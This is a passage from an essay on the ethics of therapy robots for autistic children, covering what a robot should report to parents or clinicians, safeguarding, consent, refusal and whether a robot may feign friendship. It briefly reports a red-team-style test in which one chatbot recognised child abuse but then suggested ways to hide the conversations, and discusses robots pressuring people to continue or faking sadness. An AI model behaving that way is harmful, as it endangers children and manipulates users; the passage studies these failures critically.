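When asked on their own, children said significantly more often than their parents that the robot, Haru, should tell an adult. In one story, a girl called Ellie eats an extra cookie and her parents ask Haru about it. A seven-year-old thought Haru should tell them, but her mother disagreed: "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." The mother wanted to hear the truth from her daughter and doubted that the robot's version would be accurate. Another mother called the cookie the child's own business. A ten-year-old boy said Haru could tell a teacher which sums a pupil had got wrong because that would be quicker, but his mother wanted him to talk to the teacher himself.

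These parents didn't mind knowing things about their children, but they thought the child should tell them, not a machine. They feared losing the conversation in which a child owns up. The children also had reasons to object. An 11-year-old at first accepted that Haru might tell someone Ellie's favourite cookie, but then changed her mind because "if she wanted somebody to know, she would tell someone herself."

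The joint answers ended up much closer to the parents' original answers than to the children's. A company that designs a robot by asking parents and children together what they want may therefore mostly learn what the parents want. In this group, that would have produced a more discreet robot, but with other parents it could produce a less discreet one.

Six families who chose to attend a robot workshop can't represent parents in general, and a cookie is a small matter. A mother who doesn't want reports about snacks may still want to know about bullying. The mothers could also count on talking with their child instead, but a parent whose autistic child rarely describes the school day may see the robot's report as the only account available.

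Levinson has also run workshops with teenagers. Across this work, children and families were mostly concerned about the robot's role in the home and what information it could get. The researchers recruited these participants at a museum and a summer camp, and few, if any, were autistic. For a later project on robots in hospital care, they interviewed parents, doctors and young people who were or had been cancer patients.

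Professionals are more willing to involve a robot when a child may be in danger, but only in a limited role. For *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children*, Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight experts in robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry. The experts agreed that robots should not be responsible for judgement calls, but thought a robot could be a valuable addition to the team that protects a child. For example, a robot could detect that a child has said something worrying, and a person would decide what it means and whom to tell.

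### How child therapists handle secrets

Child therapists face the same conflict, and they usually deal with it at the first meeting, before the child has said anything. They tell the child and the parents that most of what the child says will stay private, and explain the exceptions. These normally include a risk that the child will come to serious harm, is being hurt by someone, or will seriously hurt someone else.

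Parents then get summaries rather than transcripts. A therapist might tell a mother that her son has been worrying about school and that they are working on it, without repeating what he said about his teacher. A therapist who thinks the mother needs to know more will often encourage the boy to tell her himself, perhaps with the therapist there to help. Therapists generally allow more privacy as children get older, in line with the idea of evolving capacities.

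Suspected abuse is different because the law often removes the therapist's discretion. In the United States and many other countries, certain professionals, usually including therapists, doctors and teachers, must report a reasonable suspicion of child abuse to the authorities. They don't have to prove the abuse, and it isn't their job to investigate it. This is a safeguarding report, a disclosure to someone with a duty to act, made because a child may be at risk of harm. The law may therefore force a therapist to break a promise of complete secrecy to a child.

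For robots that ask children about their wellbeing, *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) recommends telling children and guardians clearly, in advance, that trusted adults may need to know about safety concerns. It also suggests handling private information in tiers, so that a child's mention of harm reaches someone who can respond while more ordinary remarks stay private.

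Deciding what to tell an adult is harder with a robot, partly because much robot therapy is skills training, where parents normally see a lot of what happens. In applied behavior analysis (ABA), practitioners often share session data with parents and teach them to continue the exercises at home. It would be strange to hide from a mother that her son copied seven gestures out of ten. But a remark he makes between two gestures is a different kind of information, and a robot that sends home a full recording of the session discloses both.

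The child also has to remember the explanation. A child may hear a warning in March and have forgotten it by May, when the robot has become a friend. Some autistic children take what people say very literally, so "I won't tell anyone" followed by a list of exceptions could sound like a contradiction, and later like a lie. It would be better for the robot to say "I tell Dr Novak if someone hurts you" (using the real clinician's name) and to repeat it often, with a picture for a child who doesn't read. When Henkel and colleagues asked 16 university students about a therapeutic robot dog, some suggested a light to show when it is recording. A child could see from the light that the robot is recording, but not who will listen.

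The last difficulty is that the reporting duty belongs to people. A therapist who hears a child describe a beating knows about it at once, but if a robot hears it at home and saves the words to a file, perhaps nobody knows. A clinic that doesn't read these files could hold evidence of abuse for months. So a clinic should either have someone check what the robot flags or tell families plainly that nobody is checking. Parents who wrongly believe that someone is checking may be less alert themselves.

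### What people expect from the setting

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, helps explain why the same disclosure can seem normal in one setting and like a betrayal in another. Under this theory, a disclosure respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Whether it fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on. Changing any of these can make a proper disclosure improper.

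A child who tells a school nurse about a rash expects her to tell the parents, but not the football coach. When the boy in the invented case tells the robot that he hates the exercises, he is the sender and the subject, the robot is the recipient, and the terms are that it won't tell his mother. If the robot repeats his words to her, she becomes a recipient and the robot breaks those terms. The theory therefore counts against telling her, even though she loves him and already knows nearly everything else about him.

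A therapeutic robot has no established social role, so people may disagree about what it should keep private. We expect a friend to keep secrets, a therapist to keep them with some exceptions, and a baby monitor to transmit everything. A child may think of the robot as a friend, while a parent thinks of it as a monitor and the clinician thinks of it as part of the treatment. Each would have reasonable expectations, but the robot couldn't meet them all. The adults can prevent some of this conflict by deciding what the robot will report before the first session and explaining the rules to the child. They could also make the robot's behavior fit those rules. For instance, a robot that reports everything to parents shouldn't invite the child to share secrets.

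A family robot can also accidentally disclose what a child has said, because it talks to several people. *CONFIDANT* (2022), which describes privacy software for social robots, points out that a robot may reveal something sensitive from one conversation in a later one with someone else. If the robot asks the boy at dinner whether he still hates his exercises, it has told everyone at the table what he said, even if it never sent a report to his mother's phone.

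Critics worry that a theory based on existing norms will protect bad ones. In some families, nobody is supposed to talk about what happens at home, and an adult who hits a child benefits from that silence. Nissenbaum answers that norms are only the starting point, and that one must also ask whether they serve the purpose of the setting and wider moral values. Therapy is meant to help the child, so a norm of silence about violence fails this test. It is less obvious whether the robot should report the boy's complaint about the exercises. His mother and his clinician could help him more if they knew, but he might stop telling the robot such things if it passed them on.

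### Who should hear what the child says

The simplest policy is to let parents see everything. A parent is legally responsible for the child and can interpret remarks that would puzzle anyone else. If a girl tells the robot that "the blue door is bad", her father may know that the blue door leads to the school toilets. Full access also avoids relying on software to pick out what matters, and it is easy to explain honestly to a child: "Mum can see what you tell me." This policy may be adequate for a four-year-old practising imitation.

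But a child who knows that a parent can read everything has a reason to stop confiding in the robot. The boy who hates his exercises might stop saying so, and the adults would lose the most useful thing he has told them. Children who don't understand the rule would confide in the robot without realizing that a parent can read what they say. The rule also gives the same access to a parent who is hurting the child.

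Confidentiality with exceptions, as therapists practise it, gives the child somewhere to complain or admit to a worry. It also fits with the mothers in the museum workshops, who seemed to want the child to do the telling. The weakness with a robot is that software would have to recognise the exceptions. A therapist can ask a gentle follow-up question and draw on years of experience, whereas software may miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Broad exceptions would leave the child little privacy, while narrow ones might mean the robot fails to report something terrible. Under the safeguarding experts' advice, the robot would decide only whether a person should look, and that person would decide whether an exception applied. The person would then see some innocent remarks that the child thought were private, which is a real harm, but probably a smaller one than leaving the decision to software.

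Under another policy, the robot passes the child's private remarks to the clinician, who decides what the parent should hear. Clinicians have training, professional duties and some distance from the family. They can also put a remark in context, or summarize it in a way that helps the parent without embarrassing the child.

In the invented case, the boy is complaining about the clinician's own protocol, so under a clinician-first rule the robot would report the complaint to the person whose work he is criticising. A good clinician would want to hear it, but a busy or defensive one might dismiss it as ordinary reluctance, and the boy's mother, who could have taken his side, would never find out. Clinicians are also rarely available at nine o'clock on a Saturday night, and a robot that a family buys for itself may have no clinician overseeing it.

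It makes sense for the robot to choose which adult to tell by how urgent the matter is, whether the adult can do something about it and whether that adult might be part of the problem. If a child says he has just swallowed a handful of tablets, the nearest safe adult needs to know within seconds, and at home that will usually be a parent. Nobody needs to hear the same evening that he dislikes a game.

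A summary isn't much of a compromise for the boy who hates the exercises, because he has told the robot only one thing and any summary that mentions the exercises gives it away. The robot could instead ask whether he would like to tell his mother or the clinician himself, or have the robot do it for him. If he still says no, it could report that he did six exercises out of ten and then stopped, provided he knows that it always reports such things. That is a fact about the session, and it gives both adults a reason to ask him how he finds the exercises. His exact words can stay private, since keeping them private will harm no one that evening. His mother should know in advance that the robot works this way, so that she can refuse it.

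### Alerts from chatbots

Chatbot companies have faced a similar choice. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Parents could not read the conversations, but they could get an alert if the company's systems detected signs that the teenager might be in danger of self-harm and human reviewers agreed. Moxie's alerts also went to parents, so OpenAI and Moxie's maker both assumed that a parent was a safe person to tell.

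A chatbot can also encourage the child to tell an adult they trust. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes a test of how well chatbots do this under pressure. The tester played a young person who shared a secret about the abuse of another child, insisted that it was probably normal, and then asked how to get the girl to keep their conversations from her parents. DeepSeek V4 declined to help with the secrecy and suggested a trusted adult or a child-protection service. Another chatbot explained the difference between ordinary privacy and hiding abuse. But at least one responded well to the account of abuse and then suggested ways to hide the conversations.

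That failure is worrying for a therapy robot that uses a language model, because the chatbot had apparently recognised the problem but gave way when the young person asked for something else. A clinic that tests only a robot's first reply to a mention of abuse could miss this failure. The robot also has to stick to that reply when the child laughs off what they said, changes the subject or begs it to forget.

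Even after a perfect reply, the child still has to do the hardest part, which is telling an adult. Tim Cubitt, a researcher on the Australian survey, told InDaily that giving a young person a phone number was probably not enough to meet a company's responsibility. He also said that Australian law did not require AI companies to redirect questions about child abuse. Telling an autistic nine-year-old to talk to an adult he trusts may not help him at all if he finds it hard to start conversations. A robot that works with a clinic can do better by alerting a particular person who knows him.

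### When the danger may be at home

In the variant of the invented case, the boy says that an adult at home hits him. Under his mother's standing request, the robot would tell her. She might be the safest person to tell, since she may not know about it and could protect him that night. But she might be the person who hits him, or be afraid of that person. The robot can't know which of these is true. If it guesses wrong, the adult who hits him learns that he has talked, and can punish him, coach him to take it back or put the robot away.

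So this information should go first to someone outside the home who has a duty to act on it, usually the clinician or a person the clinic has named. The robot escalates the concern to that person, who decides whether to make a safeguarding report. Professionals who report a concern often tell the parents as well, unless doing so could put the child in more danger. Deciding whether and when to tell this mother is the kind of judgement that the experts would keep away from robots. US health-privacy rules allow for a similar judgement. A parent can normally see a child's medical records, but a provider who reasonably believes that the parent is abusing the child can refuse to treat that parent as the child's representative.

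Parents may object that this lets a machine start an official inquiry into their family because of a sentence it may have misheard. An inquiry can be frightening even when it finds nothing, and an autistic child may find visits from strangers especially hard. The risk of a mistaken inquiry is a good reason for a trained person to listen to the boy's actual words, and perhaps talk to him, before anyone contacts the authorities, but not for sending the words to his mother first. A family in which nothing is wrong loses little if the clinician hears them an hour before she does. Parents can also agree to the arrangement at the start, when nobody is under suspicion. A parent who refuses to let the clinic hear about possible abuse should not get a robot that invites the child to confide in it.

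The robot's own reply to the boy also matters. Henkel's interviewers followed a protocol for forensic interviews, which professionals use to collect reliable accounts from children. They first had each child practise saying "I don't know" and correcting the interviewer's mistakes. They asked open questions and avoided strong reactions, because a child may change an account to please the listener. Hidden researchers chose the questions, and another researcher was ready to stop the interview if the child became upset. A home robot that improvises with a language model has none of this support. If it asks "Did your stepfather hit you?", it may suggest an answer to the boy, which could later make it harder to establish what happened.

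A robot in this position should therefore say little. It could thank the boy for telling it, say that hitting him is not okay, and explain that it is going to tell Dr Novak, whose job is to help keep him safe. It shouldn't press him for details. It also shouldn't pretend to keep the secret while sending an alert, because he will probably find out and may conclude that telling anyone is a mistake. If another person is in the room, the robot may have to wait before it explains, because announcing its plan in front of the adult who hits him would create the danger that the rule was meant to avoid.

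### When separated parents disagree

Suppose the boy's parents have separated, and the robot travels between their homes. The boy tells the robot that he doesn't like sleeping at his father's. His mother asks the robot what he has been saying about his father, and his father wants the robot to tell her nothing.

Both parents may have a legal right to information about the child's treatment, or a court may have given one of them the right to make decisions about his health. Therapists usually ask about this at the start and request a copy of any court order. Many also explain that they are treating the child and won't collect evidence for either parent. A clinic with a robot has even more reason to do this, because a robot can produce a dated, word-for-word record of what the child said in each parent's house.

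The fairest default is to give both parents the same summary of the child's treatment and to tell neither what he said about the other. Contextual integrity supports this, because he made those remarks in therapy and they would serve a very different purpose in a custody hearing. The robot shouldn't let either parent search for what he said about the other. If the parents give conflicting instructions, the robot should keep to the agreed default and refer the dispute to the clinician, since it can't read a court order and decide who is right.

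Treating both parents equally becomes dangerous when one of them is violent. A summary that mentions a new school or a Thursday swimming lesson could reveal a child's location to a father whom a court has ordered to stay away. The clinic must therefore be able to cut off one parent's access quickly, without waiting for the other parent to change the settings. If a child says he doesn't like sleeping somewhere, the reason could be an uncomfortable bed or abuse, so a clinician should hear the remark before either parent does. The clinician may only need to ask him what he doesn't like about it.

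### When a child speaks little or ambiguously

It is not always clear what a child means. Many autistic children speak very little, and some repeat phrases they have heard elsewhere (echolalia). A girl who says "he hit me, he hit me" may be describing her brother, quoting a cartoon, or using a line from the cartoon to describe her brother. Her parents or teacher may know at once. A robot that has only her words would struggle to tell, and so would a clinician who gets an alert containing only a transcript.

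Other children may communicate by pointing at a symbol, pushing the robot away or hiding under the table. Some researchers have tried to use sensors to detect what users can't easily express. Shukla, Oliver and Puig, in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), describe a robot for people with intellectual disabilities that would adapt to readings such as heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. The team chose to measure bodily signs because the professionals who advised them said that these users had limited ability to recognise and express their own emotions. The team also recognised that collecting such sensitive information raises the question of whether the robot needs it.

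When a sensor detects a child's racing heart, the child hasn't chosen to tell anyone, and may not even know that the robot can detect it. A child wearing a sensor can't keep a feeling private by saying nothing. But if a child can't report that something is wrong, a bodily sign may be the only warning anyone gets. It would be unfair for children who speak fluently to have a route to help that other children lack.

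The robot could pass on what it observed without adding an explanation. For example, it could report that a girl left the table each time the game used a man's voice, which an adult can look into. It would have no basis for concluding that she is afraid of her father, and that conclusion may be hard to remove once it is in a record. Normally, a parent is the best person to interpret such an observation and should hear it early. If the observation might be about the parent, the clinician should ask someone else who knows the child well, such as a teacher. Several weak signs over a month may deserve attention even when none of them would on its own, so someone has to review the records from time to time.

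Adults can look back at what a child said only if the robot keeps records, and keeping fewer records is one of the best protections a child has. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (2021) describes a school study in which autistic children used Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. The researchers asked parents and children for consent, and the children could choose not to interact with the robot. It stored no sound or video and had no internet connection, so nobody could later retrieve what a child had said to it. A researcher and school staff, trained to recognise the children's distress, were there to respond.

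That arrangement protects privacy well because people in the room notice what the child says. If a child uses the same robot alone at home, nobody is there to notice, and anyone who understands the child well enough to interpret an ambiguous sentence will never hear it. A short recording that only the clinician can open, and that the system soon deletes, would let the clinician check what the child said.

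## When should the child's refusal or preference prevail?

The boy in the invented case hates his eye-contact exercises. Whether he has to do them is a separate question from who should be told, and it depends partly on what he is refusing. He may not want the robot at all, he may like the robot but hate this one exercise, or he may object to the goal because he sees no reason to look people in the eye. He may say the same "no" to the robot in each case, but adults should not always give it the same weight.

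### The robot, the exercise and the goal

Before a child can assent to sessions with a robot, he needs an explanation, in words or pictures he can follow, of what the robot will do and what will happen if he says no. His refusal also has to take effect, even if he agreed a few days earlier.

Adults have very little reason to override a child who doesn't want the robot. A session with NAO would probably never be urgent enough to meet the AMA's test for doing so. The child can also practise the same skills with a person, which worked about as well in the DREAM trials. Some encouragement is reasonable, since many autistic children are wary of anything new. A nervous child could watch from the doorway and try again next week. If he still refuses after a few calm attempts, the adults should put the robot away.

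Refusing an exercise is more ordinary, like refusing to brush teeth, which parents don't treat as a veto. The child should know what is coming, how long it will last and how to stop or swap it, but he and the adults needn't renegotiate it every time. Adults may coax him, shorten the exercise or return to it later. They can justify insisting if the skill, such as stopping at a kerb, protects him from real danger and he can't learn it in a way he likes better. Even then, a person rather than the robot should insist, because a person can see when he has had enough.

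Therapists who use robots already expect refusals. For *Beyond the Session* (2023), Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues interviewed nine people in the United States who had operated robots in sessions with neurodivergent children, such as those with autism or ADHD. A teacher they call Holly prepared more activities than a session needed, in case a child wasn't interested in one, and said it could take two or three attempts to work out why. Alissa, a behaviour technician, typed two books into the robot beforehand and let the child choose between them. The robot at home can't offer such alternatives if its protocol contains only ten eye-contact exercises.

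A child can agree to a goal only if he understands what the skill is for, which a four-year-old usually can't but a nine-year-old often can. In the accounts that Elbeleidy and colleagues collected, parents and therapists typically set the goals, with contributions from teachers and sometimes insurers. But the same researchers cite evidence that treatment works better when therapists agree on goals with the client, so there are both practical and ethical reasons to ask the child. Adults may keep a goal the child rejects if it protects him or gives him something he will need to make his own choices, such as a way to say that he is in pain. It is much more controversial to count eye contact as such a goal.

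A preference usually has less weight than a refusal, because disappointing a child is different from making him go through something he is trying to escape. The robot can play a different song if a child wants one, but his parents can say no if he wants to spend the whole evening with it. They have a reason to, since there are signs that Qrobot may have drawn some autistic children away from people.

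### A robot in the corridor

In the school study with Pepper, autistic pupils decided for themselves whether to approach the robot. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* reports that it stood in a corridor of a British special school for three weeks in June 2021. About 50 pupils aged 13 to 16 could walk up to it at any time during the school day. Pepper spoke, and the pupils answered by pressing large picture buttons, so those who didn't speak could use it too. Pupils could choose from eight activities, including a story, a dance, calm music, a joke and a cuddle.

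Pupils and teachers had helped to choose these activities. In the focus groups, pupils showed more interest in a robot that would help with their feelings than in one that would teach them social skills. One pupil said they found it very hard to make friends with people and were "a robot person".

A critic of DREAM has argued that a robot can increase an autistic child's autonomy only if the child tells the robot what to do, and not the other way round. Pepper worked roughly this way, but it wasn't being used to teach anything, so the study can't show whether a robot that follows the child's lead could also provide therapy.

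Avoiding Pepper was harder than ignoring it. One pupil came into school through a different door so as not to see it, and staff learned that this pupil feared any digital technology that didn't work properly. Another pupil, whose classroom was next to the robot, kept saying "That stupid robot, I don't like it" and asking when it would go. The researchers offered several times to interrupt the study, but the school insisted that it continue. That pupil's teacher said he then spent more time in class and engaged more with his work, whereas before he had spent much of his time in the corridor.

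The boy may have stayed in class because the robot was in the corridor, so this may not be the happy outcome it sounds like. Even if he did learn more, he had not agreed to the arrangement, and a child's right to refuse isn't worth much if he has to give up his usual way into school to avoid the robot. The school also had other pupils to consider, including some who loved Pepper, and one boy's dislike needn't have ended the study for all of them. Putting the robot in a room with a door might have suited everyone.

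### Refusing without words

A child who speaks little may refuse by turning away, crying, covering his ears, hitting or leaving, but any of these can also mean something else. Some autistic children look away so they can listen, and a child who leaves the table may just need the toilet. Rocking or humming can be a way to stay calm in an overwhelming room.

A robot that judges success by gaze is particularly likely to miss a child's refusal. In DREAM's joint-attention exercise, a child who turned away because he wanted to stop would have looked much the same on camera as one who hadn't understood. The therapist at his side could tell the difference, but a robot alone with him at home might just keep asking. The robot may also record a good session when a child sits still and looks at the right picture because he has learned that protest is useless.

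A child may refuse for reasons unrelated to the robot. Alissa told Elbeleidy's team about a child who hadn't slept and had been constipated for four days. From that child's point of view, she said, being asked to identify an item he didn't care about was "dumb", and scratching was a natural response. *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (Richardson and Coeckelbergh, 2017), the report of DREAM's own ethics team, quotes someone who described a boy upset by a change of taxi driver. When he got out of the taxi, he hit someone who said hello, and staff ended up restraining him. They later adopted an approach that starts by asking what a child is trying to communicate.

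A robot would have detected the blow but had no information about the taxi. When a child may be refusing, it should therefore pause and get an adult to look, rather than try to explain the behaviour itself. An unnecessary pause takes a few minutes from the child's practice, whereas carrying on by mistake makes him endure something he was trying to stop and teaches him that his refusals don't count.

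Asking an autistic child how he feels may not help. Zohar, Benhamou and Laban (2026), in *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults*, report estimates that 50 to 65 per cent of autistic adults have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's feelings. One of the five autistic men in their study wished for a button that would put his feelings into words. Using a stop button requires much less self-knowledge, because a child can want something to end without knowing why.

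A behavioural therapist might object that a robot that stops on request rewards refusal, so the child will press the button whenever a task gets hard. This can happen. A common answer within ABA is to teach the child to ask for a break, give him a short one when he asks, and then return to an easier version of the task. Asking for a break is then one of the communication skills he is learning, and more useful than most. But the button has to work reliably, or he will go back to hitting. If he presses it at every eye-contact exercise for two weeks, the adults should conclude that he objects to the exercise and should not try to wear him down.

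### Should a robot teach eye contact?

The neurodiversity movement draws on the social model of disability, which attributes much of a disabled person's difficulty to a society that expects everyone to function the same way. On this view, eye-contact training tries to change the wrong person, because a boy who looks at the table while he talks harms nobody, and a listener who is uncomfortable could get used to it. Richardson and Coeckelbergh mention a member of an autistic adults' group whose T-shirt read "eye contact is overrated". They also point out that in some cultures it is disrespectful for a young person to hold an older person's gaze.

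Critics also worry that such training may harm the child. Many autistic adults describe masking, or camouflaging, which means suppressing their natural behaviour or imitating other people's to pass as non-autistic. Zohar and colleagues cite research on the mental effort and emotional strain this causes. They also draw on Damian Milton's "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If that is right, a robot that teaches only non-autistic manners doesn't address non-autistic people's part in the misunderstanding, and may teach the child to mask.

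DREAM's ethics team also challenged the project's premise that autistic children would prefer a robot to a person. The project's plan had inferred this from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's theory that autistic children are drawn to predictable systems. The ethics team argued that these children are social, but in a different way. At the experiments in Romania, the team saw children trying to keep their parents close by. A six-year-old boy in robot therapy told Richardson that NAO was his friend, but when asked whom he liked playing with most, he chose the therapist.

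Clinicians and many parents reply that a child who can't communicate depends on other people to guess what he wants. Teaching him to ask, answer and object gives him more choices, including the choice to refuse therapy. Elbeleidy and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the neurodiversity movement, accept that neurodivergent people often benefit from adapting to what society expects, and that some children need help to stop injuring themselves. Parents can't change every classmate and future employer, so they may reasonably want to prepare their child for the ones he will meet.

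But parents don't all want the same training. Richardson and Coeckelbergh's team interviewed four parents of children in robot therapy in Romania and eight parents of autistic children in England. All wanted more therapy for their children, but they disagreed about applied behaviour analysis (ABA). Some called it "robotic" because it repeats and rewards the same behaviour, and many doubted that what children learned this way would carry over to other situations. One parent described a programme of seven or eight hours a day, with one week off for the seaside. Exhausted parents who have waited years for any help may also accept a goal they would question if they had more options.

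Autistic people are divided as well. Many members of a Leicestershire social group for people aged 16 to 65 diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome (now part of the autism diagnosis) chose to attend sessions on social skills, such as what to do at a party. Young adults there told researchers they had wanted friends at school, but their classmates had bullied them or turned them away. Their accounts support both sides, because they wanted to get better at socialising but their classmates were also at fault.

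The five men in Zohar's study, aged 18 to 52, listed twelve aspects of communication on which they wanted a robot's feedback, including eye contact. They wanted to rehearse with it in private for real situations until they no longer needed it. "The robot should teach us to live without it," one said. They also wanted it to disagree with them, because a partner that always agrees is poor practice for dealing with people. Five male volunteers can't represent autistic adults, let alone autistic children, and people who reject such training would have had little reason to attend a session on robots that provide it. Zohar and colleagues cite a study by Frenkel and colleagues in which autistic adults raised more concerns than other groups about robot-assisted social training, although their overall acceptance ratings weren't significantly different.

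Still, these men show that the wish for help with eye contact doesn't come only from non-autistic people. They had chosen the help, could stop whenever they liked, and had their own purposes, such as seeming reliable in a job interview. None of this is true of the boy in the invented case. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who gets to decide and when.

Asking what a child would lose by waiting helps decide whether his refusal should prevail. A child who has no way to say that he is in pain needs to learn one before he is old enough to choose his own therapy, so adults should teach him even if he dislikes the work, while looking for a method he can tolerate. Eye contact can usually wait, because he can still practise it at sixteen if he wants to prepare for a job interview. Meanwhile, if the purpose is to show his teacher that he is paying attention, he could nod or say "I'm listening".

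The boy's objection to the goal should prevail until trials show that practising eye contact with a robot makes other children friendlier to him. The trials so far don't show this. His mother might answer that waiting also does harm, because a boy whom other children shun at nine can't get those friendships back at sixteen. That is the best argument for the exercises, but it depends on their having that effect.

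### Can anyone give informed consent to a social robot?

The discussion so far has assumed that a child who says yes knows what he is agreeing to. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk and colleagues doubt that even adults do. Informed consent requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to and to be free to decide, and the paper argues that a social robot interferes with both. Its face, voice and movements prompt people to respond to it as though it were alive, even when they have been told it is a machine. Someone can therefore have all the facts and still not act on them.

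In one experiment, people did dull, repetitive tasks under a robot's direction. The experimenters had told them that they could quit at any time. When they tried to, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, including some who thought it couldn't respond to anything unexpected. A nine-year-old may therefore find it very hard to stop when a robot urges them to continue, even if they know they're allowed to.

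The experiment doesn't prove quite that much, because people also obey human experimenters, and some participants may have carried on for the sake of the study rather than because the robot had any special power over them. Berzuk and colleagues collected no new data. People can also react to something without losing the ability to decide about it. They cry at films they know are fiction, for example, and can still leave the cinema. A social response to a robot undermines consent only if it stops someone from leaving or hides something they needed to know.

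It is also unclear how well the argument fits autistic children. Elbeleidy and colleagues cite research suggesting that autistic children lack the usual tendency to see human qualities in things, which might protect them. But they also cite a brain-scan study suggesting that autistic people may respond to robots much as other people respond to humans, which might make them more vulnerable. Individual children surely differ. When Richardson asked an autistic eight-year-old in England whether he would like to meet a robot, he replied, "Why are you acting like it's a person?" He explained that people are alive and robots aren't, and that robots couldn't really be friends because they don't have emotions. The six-year-old in Romania, by contrast, described a robot as a machine and then as a pet.

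The eight-year-old understood that a robot isn't a person, but he could have understood that without knowing whether it was recording him. Berzuk and colleagues recommend making a robot's appearance match what it can do as closely as possible. For example, its cameras should be off when its eyes are closed. They concede that explaining the technology may help parents much more than it helps an autistic child.

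Berzuk and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but if an appealing robot makes it easier for a child to say yes, his yes is weaker evidence of what he wants than it seems. A no is better evidence, because he has said it despite the robot's appeal. Adults should therefore keep checking a yes, for instance by asking again on another day without the robot in the room, and should be slow to explain away a no.

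### May the robot call itself a friend?

Berzuk and colleagues describe the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two ways a robot can deceive people about itself. It can seem to have an ability it lacks, such as caring, or it can hide one it has, for example by averting its painted eyes while it keeps watching through a camera on the side of its head. Danaher regards the hidden camera as a betrayal and pretended feelings as less serious. Berzuk and colleagues think the pretence may matter more with children, who could come to believe in a relationship the robot can't have.

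Therapists already use small deceptions of this kind. If Alissa hadn't programmed the book a child asked for, she would say the robot was tired and they would have to wait until next week. She also had a button that made the robot announce a nap just before its battery ran out. A child loses nothing by believing in the nap, and for some children it may be less upsetting than seeing the robot suddenly shut off. But "the robot is tired" would be a bad answer to a child who asks whether his mother can hear him. A reasonable limit is that the pretence must never hide anything that would change what the child says or whether he wants to continue.

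That limit creates a problem for robots that an adult secretly controls. The therapists Elbeleidy's team interviewed said that children felt safer with a robot than with an adult. One described a "perceived power shift", because the therapist was bigger and older and the robot less intimidating. If the child doesn't know that the therapist is choosing the robot's words, he feels safer partly because he is mistaken about who is talking to him, and he might tell the robot something he wouldn't have told her. Telling him that "Anna helps the robot talk" would be honest, and many children would probably happily keep playing.

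The DREAM researchers surveyed 416 people online in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England about attachment and several other issues, and dropped 22 incomplete responses. Participants watched a one-minute video about social robots and then rated statements about whether various uses were "ethically acceptable".

| Is it ethically acceptable ... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| to use social robots in therapy for autistic children? | 85% |
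| for the robot to monitor progress and help with diagnosis? | 84% |
| for the robot to record and store information? | 78% |
| to make robots that look like animals? | 74% |
| to make robots that look like humans? | 55% |
| for autistic children to see the robot as a friend? | 43% |
| for autistic children to become attached to it? | 40% |

Forty-four per cent opposed using robots to replace therapists. Richardson and Coeckelbergh suggest that people feared the robot would replace human relationships, or that the child would be distressed when it went away.

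These figures are less informative than they look. Only 23 per cent of the participants were parents of autistic children and 17 per cent therapists or teachers, so most were neither. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated the larger percentages. "Friend" could mean what a child calls a teddy bear or someone he believes cares about him, and a parent might accept one and not the other. The 57 per cent who didn't endorse friendship didn't necessarily object to it. On human-looking robots, 55 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed, so about a quarter did neither. The statement about recording didn't specify who would have access to the information. A question about how a child sees the robot doesn't settle what the robot may say about itself, or whether it may press a reluctant child to continue.

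Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. One girl at the school with Pepper often listened to its stories, stroked its head and held its hand. On the evening it left, she told her father that she was sad and hoped to meet Pepper again one day. He wrote to the researchers that seeing the robot had become "the highlight of her days", and that this was a very strong reaction for her. She missed something she had enjoyed, as children miss a favourite teacher. The researchers had prepared for the departure by having Pepper say goodbye at an assembly and letting pupils see it before it left. Families with a robot at home need a similar plan, particularly as the company behind it may close without warning.

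The parents the ethics team interviewed didn't fear that a robot would become more important to their child than they were. They compared it with tablets and computer games, and worried more about how long their children spent on such devices. But a child's bond with a robot is different from one with a tablet because the robot can ask for things.

Using a child's bond with the robot to get him to obey is a problem. All therapy involves some persuasion, and ABA openly uses rewards. A robot that says "well done" after a correct answer is giving the child feedback he is free to ignore. If it says "I'll be sad if you stop", it is asking him to look after feelings it doesn't have, and a kind child may do as it asks. He would then be continuing out of attachment to the robot, not because he wants to or because the exercise is good for him. An autistic child who takes words literally may be especially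 likely to believe that the robot will be sad.

Adults who think an exercise is important enough to insist on can insist openly, rather than have the robot act sad when a child refuses. The child can then be angry with them and argue back, but he can't negotiate with programmed sadness. A clinician could argue that this white lie is acceptable if it gets him through practice he will later be glad to have done, and it might. But if he discovers the trick, he may stop trusting the robot when it tells him something that matters, such as whom it will alert if somebody hurts him.

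The robot can still be warm. It can say it likes playing this game with him, as a character in a story might. If he asks whether it is really his friend, it can say it is a robot and they play together. It can invite him once to try another exercise. When he says he has had enough, it should say "Okay, we'll stop" in the same friendly voice it uses for praise, and offer him something else. If he walks away, it shouldn't call him back.

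## How closely should the robot follow the clinician's plan?

If the robot stops when the boy in the invented case has had enough, he might do six eye-contact exercises instead of the ten in his clinician's protocol. Few clinicians would object to that. It is harder to say whether the robot should also be allowed to skip an exercise that bores him, make the next one easier or swap eye contact for something he likes. Any of these changes might suit him better, but each would take him further from the treatment his clinician chose and is responsible for.

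### How DREAM divided the work

In the DREAM project, the robot followed the protocol by default and a therapist could overrule it. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes how the software was meant to work.

The system first collects data from cameras and microphones around the therapy table. The software uses the camera with the clearest view of the child's face to estimate the position of the head and irises, and works out from these where the child is looking. A depth-sensing camera tracks ten of the child's joints so the software can recognise gestures. Other programs track the toys on the table, detect key words and classify facial expressions.

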